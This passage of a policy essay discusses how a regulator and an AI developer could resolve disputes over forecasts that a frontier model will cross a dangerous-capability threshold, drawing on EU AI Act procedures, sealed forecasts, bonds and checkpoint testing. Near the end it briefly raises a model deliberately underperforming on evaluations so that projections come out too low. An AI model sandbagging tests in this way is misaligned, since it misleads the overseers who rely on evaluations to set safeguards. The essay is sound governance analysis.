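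The two sides may also disagree about how uncertain they are. If the developer kept its score of 160 but used a standard deviation of 10 instead of 8, its forecast would rise from 16 to 21 percent and the duties would apply. Both sides should therefore submit the score and the standard deviation as well as the final probability.

### Facts and judgments

An official with the right to inspect the run's settings can settle the dispute about arithmetic by checking whether they specify 8-bit or 16-bit. The dispute about the token limit is even easier to settle, because the body wrote the question and its limit applies. If the wording was unclear, the body should correct it and both sides should forecast again. The efficiency dispute needs a little more work, but the developer could cheaply do a few new small runs with its current methods.

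Settling the facts may end the dispute. If the body is right about both the arithmetic and the newer methods, the developer's own forecast rises to a score of 162 and a 23 percent chance, so the duties apply whatever either side believes about post-training. If the body is wrong about both, its forecast falls to a score of 164 and a 31 percent chance, and the two sides still disagree about whether the duties apply.

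Documents can't resolve the remaining three points of disagreement, which come from post-training. Trying the planned reinforcement learning on the developer's previous model would narrow the gap, but someone would still have to judge whether the new model will benefit as much as the old one.

The two sides can at least make their judgments visible. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) points out that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would show such choices without dictating them. Forecasters could adopt something similar. If the developer writes "7 points, leaving out the switch to reasoning models because it happened only once" instead of just "7 points", the body can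 dispute the reason for the omission as well as the number.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of future models, which would make a good checklist for a dispute that doesn't fit the table. They think evaluators could track everything that makes models more capable if developers must report it honestly. They are much more pessimistic about other assumptions, such as whether warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. This distinction is close to the one between facts and judgments. They would also let a regulator stop development if the developer can't justify its assumptions. That seems too strict for a dispute over testing duties, because the body can't rigorously justify its 10 points either.

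Even on matters of fact, officials can rely on a developer's claims only as far as they can check them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. An office without that capacity has to decide whether to trust the developer's arithmetic because it can't check it.

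### Sealed forecasts

Both sides should finish their forecasts before seeing each other's. Otherwise one side may adjust its forecast toward the other's, and agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

Each side writes down its score, standard deviation, probability and main assumptions, and files a digital fingerprint of the document by the same deadline. The next day they exchange the documents and confirm that the fingerprints match. Either side may then revise its forecast, but the originals stay on record, and the outside scorer scores both versions. The technology for this already exists. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have to submit their AI Act documents through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality and integrity of what they send.

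Sealing the forecasts stops each side from copying the other, but either can still deliberately skew its own. A developer that expects a 24 percent chance can report 19 percent and avoid the duties. Nobody could prove bad faith from a single run, because both numbers would be reasonable.

Officials are more likely to forecast too high, since the public will blame them for missing a dangerous model but will hardly notice a needless test. Suppose an official expects 19 times as much blame for a missed crossing as for a needless precaution. By the same formula that produced the 20 percent cutoff, that official would personally want to act above 5 percent, and could trigger action by reporting 21 percent when the evidence supports only 6 percent. Officials may instead forecast too low if they are under pressure from a minister who wants to please the industry.

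The law could let a developer that believes its low forecast back it with money. Suppose the duties would cost $15 million, and the developer could instead post a $75 million bond that it would lose if the finished model crossed the threshold. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance of crossing is 20 percent. If the developer thinks the chance is 16 percent, its expected loss on the bond is $12 million, so it should post the bond. At 24 percent the expected loss is $18 million, so it should accept the duties.

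The bond has serious drawbacks, though. An overconfident developer would accept it in good faith and still be wrong, the money wouldn't recover a stolen model, and with 75 million at stake, the company would have a strong incentive to dispute the final test. The bond might work for testing duties but not for security requirements.

### Whose number counts

If the two sides still disagree after they have checked the facts, the law has to specify which number to use. The next table applies several possible rules to the example, assuming that an expert panel would forecast 25 percent.

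| Rule | Number that decides | Do the duties apply? | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official forecast | 40% | Yes | The developer if officials lean high, the public if they lean low |
| The higher forecast | 40% | Yes | Mostly the developer |
| The average | 28% | Yes | Whichever side exaggerates less |
| The developer's, if within 15 percentage points of the official one | 40%, because the gap is 24 | Yes | The public for small gaps, the developer for large ones |
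| The developer's, if within 25 percentage points | 16% | No | Mostly the public |
| The panel's forecast | 25% | Yes | Either, depending on the panel |

The developer pays for precautions nobody needed if the forecast overstates the model's danger, but an understated forecast can leave a dangerous model without precautions, and members of the public, such as the owners of networks it can break into, may be harmed.

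The 20 percent cutoff comes from counting a needless precaution as a loss of 1 and a missed crossing as a loss of 4. If the developer's 16 percent is right, the average loss is 0.84 from applying the duties and 0.64 from waiving them, so applying them adds 0.20. If the official 40 percent is right, the average loss is 0.60 from applying the duties and 1.60 from waiving them, so waiving them adds 1.00. Since wrongly waiving the duties is five times worse than wrongly applying them, officials should waive them only if they are more than five-sixths sure that the developer's forecast is right. It is hard to see how they could be that sure when their own staff disagree.

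Always using the higher forecast would bias the result upward, even if both sides are honest. If each forecast has an independent error of 8 points, the higher of the two will be about 4.5 points too high on average. The developer's forecast would also count only when it was higher, so the company would lose nothing by always submitting a very low figure.

Averaging the two forecasts reduces random error but rewards exaggeration. If the official forecast is 40 percent and the developer submits zero, the average is exactly 20, which isn't above the cutoff, so the developer escapes the duties. Officials who expect this will raise their own forecast, and after a few years neither forecast would be very informative.

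If the government uses the developer's number whenever it falls within a set range of the official one, it in effect endorses that number and gives the developer a reason to submit the lowest number in the range. Sealed forecasts help, because a developer that has to guess the official number may guess wrong and fall outside the range, and then its number isn't used. But the outcome depends on how wide the range is. In the example, raising the limit from 15 to 25 percentage points removes the duties altogether, and no one has a principled way to choose between those limits.

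An expert panel could do better, particularly if the law used the middle of the three forecasts. The middle of 16, 25 and 40 is 25, and it stays at 25 if the developer submits zero or the officials submit 90. But it would be hard to find panel members who understand large training runs, can read a secret plan within days and have no stake in the answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for choosing outside experts to evaluate models. The Commission has to consider any shared ownership or staff, and contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert who isn't independent. A forecasting law could copy these rules, but the field is so small that they might exclude nearly everyone.

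The official forecast is probably the best default for duties that cost little and end if the model tests below the threshold. The Federal Reserve's use of its own projections for bank capital is a precedent. Using the official forecast also makes one body responsible for the number, and a scorer can compare that body's record with the results. A mistaken decision to delay a run costs the developer much more, so for that decision it is worth paying for a panel whenever the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

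### The European rebuttal procedure

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act contains the closest existing procedure for such a dispute. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When a company notifies the European Commission of such a model, it may argue that the model is an exception. The article requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics.

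The company has to send these arguments with its notification. The notification may be due before training starts, so the arguments may have to be based on a forecast. Under the Commission's guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), the company should include what it knows about the model's achieved or anticipated abilities, such as benchmark results it has predicted from scaling analyses.

The developer has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The guidelines rule out the argument that planned safeguards will make the model safe. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and the example run exceeds it by a factor of 37. The developer's 16 percent would hardly help its case, because the Commission would ask whether the model will match the most advanced models in general, and that standard rises as those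 models improve.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the company a draft decision, lets it reply and gives it access to the file. The final decision must give reasons. The duties continue to apply during this process. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that after a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold.

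After an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or turn out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. A forecasting law should copy this rule, because a developer that wins a dispute by promising little reinforcement learning could otherwise add more later.

Article 52 also allows reassessment, but only of models that the Commission has designated as risky on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The company can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new and objective reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The text doesn't give the same right to a company whose rebuttal failed, but that company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. The guidelines don't bind the court,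 and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

These periods are long compared with a training run. If the Commission had designated the example model on the day training started, the developer could not have asked for a reassessment until September 1, 2027, a month after the model was due to be finished. A court would very likely take longer.

It is unclear whether any company had used the rebuttal by December 2026. Reported enforcement has dealt with other matters. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and in November Uuk summarized a report that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.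 The rules on designation may also develop slowly. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission document gave low priority that year to the criteria for designating models.

The European procedure has one important weakness as a model for forecasting disputes. The Commission can reject a company's forecast as unconvincing without making its own, so testers can't later show that the Commission predicted badly. A forecasting body that rejects a developer's forecast of 16 percent has to give its own number.

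### Settling the dispute during the run

The two sides can also settle some of the dispute by testing the model during training. Before the run starts, they agree on the tests, the fractions of compute at which testers will run them, and what will happen after each result. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to develop a model further only if they assess that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. Belfield wants companies to plan monitoring for this purpose, and agreed tests would let outsiders check it.

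A checkpoint from the middle of a run underperforms because the developer hasn't yet reduced the size of the training steps or done the post-training. To get a fairer preview, the developer can copy the checkpoint, finish the copy quickly and give it a short version of the planned reinforcement learning. If this takes 3 percent of the pretraining compute, it would occupy the whole cluster for less than three days and cost about $13 million, less than a tenth of the cost of leaving the chips idle for a month.

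In the example run, the developer makes the copy on April 15, 2027, halfway through pretraining. Testers run the agreed tests on it and use the results to project the finished model's score. Say this projection has an error of 6 points, mainly because the trial of reinforcement learning was so short. Each side then combines the projection with its original forecast, which had an error of 8 points. The more accurate number gets more weight:

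weight on the projection = 8² ÷ (8² + 6²) = 0.64.

The original forecast gets the remaining weight of 0.36. If the two errors are independent, the updated forecast has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The gap between the two sides shrinks from 6 points to about 2, because both now give most weight to the same evidence.

Suppose the duties start above 20 percent and lapse once the official forecast falls below 10 percent. The gap keeps the duties from switching on and off with every small change. Above 50 percent, officials may consider pausing the run.

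| Projected score from the April tests | Official forecast | Developer's forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 7% | 3% | The duties lapse |
| 164 | 25% | 13% | The duties continue, and so does the dispute |
| 168 | 44% | 27% | The duties continue, and the developer's own number now supports them |
| 174 | 74% | 58% | Officials may pause the run |

The two sides still disagree about the 20 percent cutoff only if the projection falls between about 163 and 166. Outside that range, they agree about the cutoff, and neither has to admit that its first forecast was wrong.

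The testers need good access to the checkpoint and some privacy. For formal evaluations, the EU's implementing regulation lets the Commission request as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model weights. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the developer to copy the break-ins and train the model on them. These powers might cover a checkpoint, because the Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run, but no court has ruled on this.

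### What checkpoints miss

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about post-training, which happens after the last pretraining checkpoint. According to the developer's formula, completing a training run with half the compute would raise the final loss by only about 0.012, which would lower the index by roughly one point. Post-training is expected to add 7 to 10 points in the two months after pretraining ends. If it adds 10 points at a steady rate, the model will gain a point about every six days. Even the UK AI Security Institute's quick tests take one to two weeks, so the model could gain another point or two before testers finish writing up a result.

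Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators must test often enough to catch warning signs before the dangerous ability appears, and that nobody can predict how much time they will have. A schedule that tests at a quarter, half and three-quarters of pretraining compute would therefore run most of its tests at the wrong time. Testing once or twice during pretraining and at least three times during reinforcement learning would be better.

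A preview based on a short trial of reinforcement learning is more likely to understate than overstate what the full program will achieve, so the 6-point error isn't symmetrical. The developer could make this worse by leaving the network-security tasks out of the trial, or by adding them after the last agreed test. The trial should use the same mix of tasks as the plan, and if that mix changes, any duties that have lapsed should resume.

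Abilities can appear suddenly, as in the Zero Energy test, so testers should count completed steps as well as successful break-ins. Barnett and Thiergart also raise the possibility that a model will deliberately underperform on a test. In that case the projection will be too low, and both sides will wrongly become more confident.

Tests of a checkpoint can't measure the effects of later reinforcement learning or of better software for using the model, so the duties should lapse only for the version that testers examined.

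### Appeals

An appeal has to fit into the three months between the filing of the plan and the start of the run. The two sides could exchange sealed forecasts on January 5, 2027, and spend two weeks finding the causes of the disagreement. The body could send a draft decision with its reasons on January 20. If the developer then had 21 days to reply, the minimum that the EU's implementing regulation allows a company facing a possible fine, its reply would be due on February 10. A final decision a week later would leave 12 days before the start. This schedule is tight but possible if the parties argue only about the three points from post-training.

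The developer may have trouble answering the official forecast because some of the evidence is secret. For example, the body may expect 10 points from post-training because a similar plan produced 10 points at a rival, and it can't show the developer the rival's plan. When a company faces an EU fine, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted file, on condition that they don't reveal its contents to the company that hired them. If they take a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they have to report it. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional cases, if disclosure would do more harm than good.

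Testing duties should stay in force during an appeal, as they do under Article 52. If the developer wins, it will have paid for a few tests it didn't need to run. If officials suspended the duties and the developer then lost, the run might be over before the duties resumed.

An order to delay the run, however, does most of its damage before a court can hear the case. Leaving the cluster idle for even a 21-day reply period would cost about $100 million. The expert panel should review such an order before the start date, and the order should expire on a fixed day unless officials renew it. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if it finds initial evidence that the company has broken the law. A high forecast is not evidence of that, so a legislature that wants officials to delay runs based on forecasts has to give them that power explicitly.

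### If the official forecast is wrong

A harmless model does not prove the officials wrong, although a developer that complied with the duties before producing one will feel that it does. If the forecasts are accurate, 60 percent of the models given a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold should stay below it.

This makes it unwise to compensate developers according to how the model turns out. Suppose officials accurately forecast a 60 percent chance that a model will cross the threshold, and they delay the run for 30 days, which costs the developer $144 million. If the government had to repay that sum whenever the model stayed below the threshold, it would pay 40 percent of the time, or about $58 million per delay on average, even though each delay was justified. Officials would soon learn to avoid these payments by forecasting just under 50 percent.

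Compensating a developer is fairer when the forecasting body was careless, for instance if it entered the wrong compute figure, ignored its published method or leaked the developer's plan. Existing law makes even this difficult. US law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions, and EU institutions pay only for sufficiently serious breaches of rules that protect the claimant. Legislators could set up a small fund to compensate developers for clear mistakes, which might make them more willing to accept the official forecast.

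The opposite error may do more harm. If the official forecast is 10 percent and someone uses the finished model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital will probably recover nothing from the forecasting body. It should still be able to sue the developer, which chose the training plan, knew more about it than officials did and could have taken precautions that no law required.
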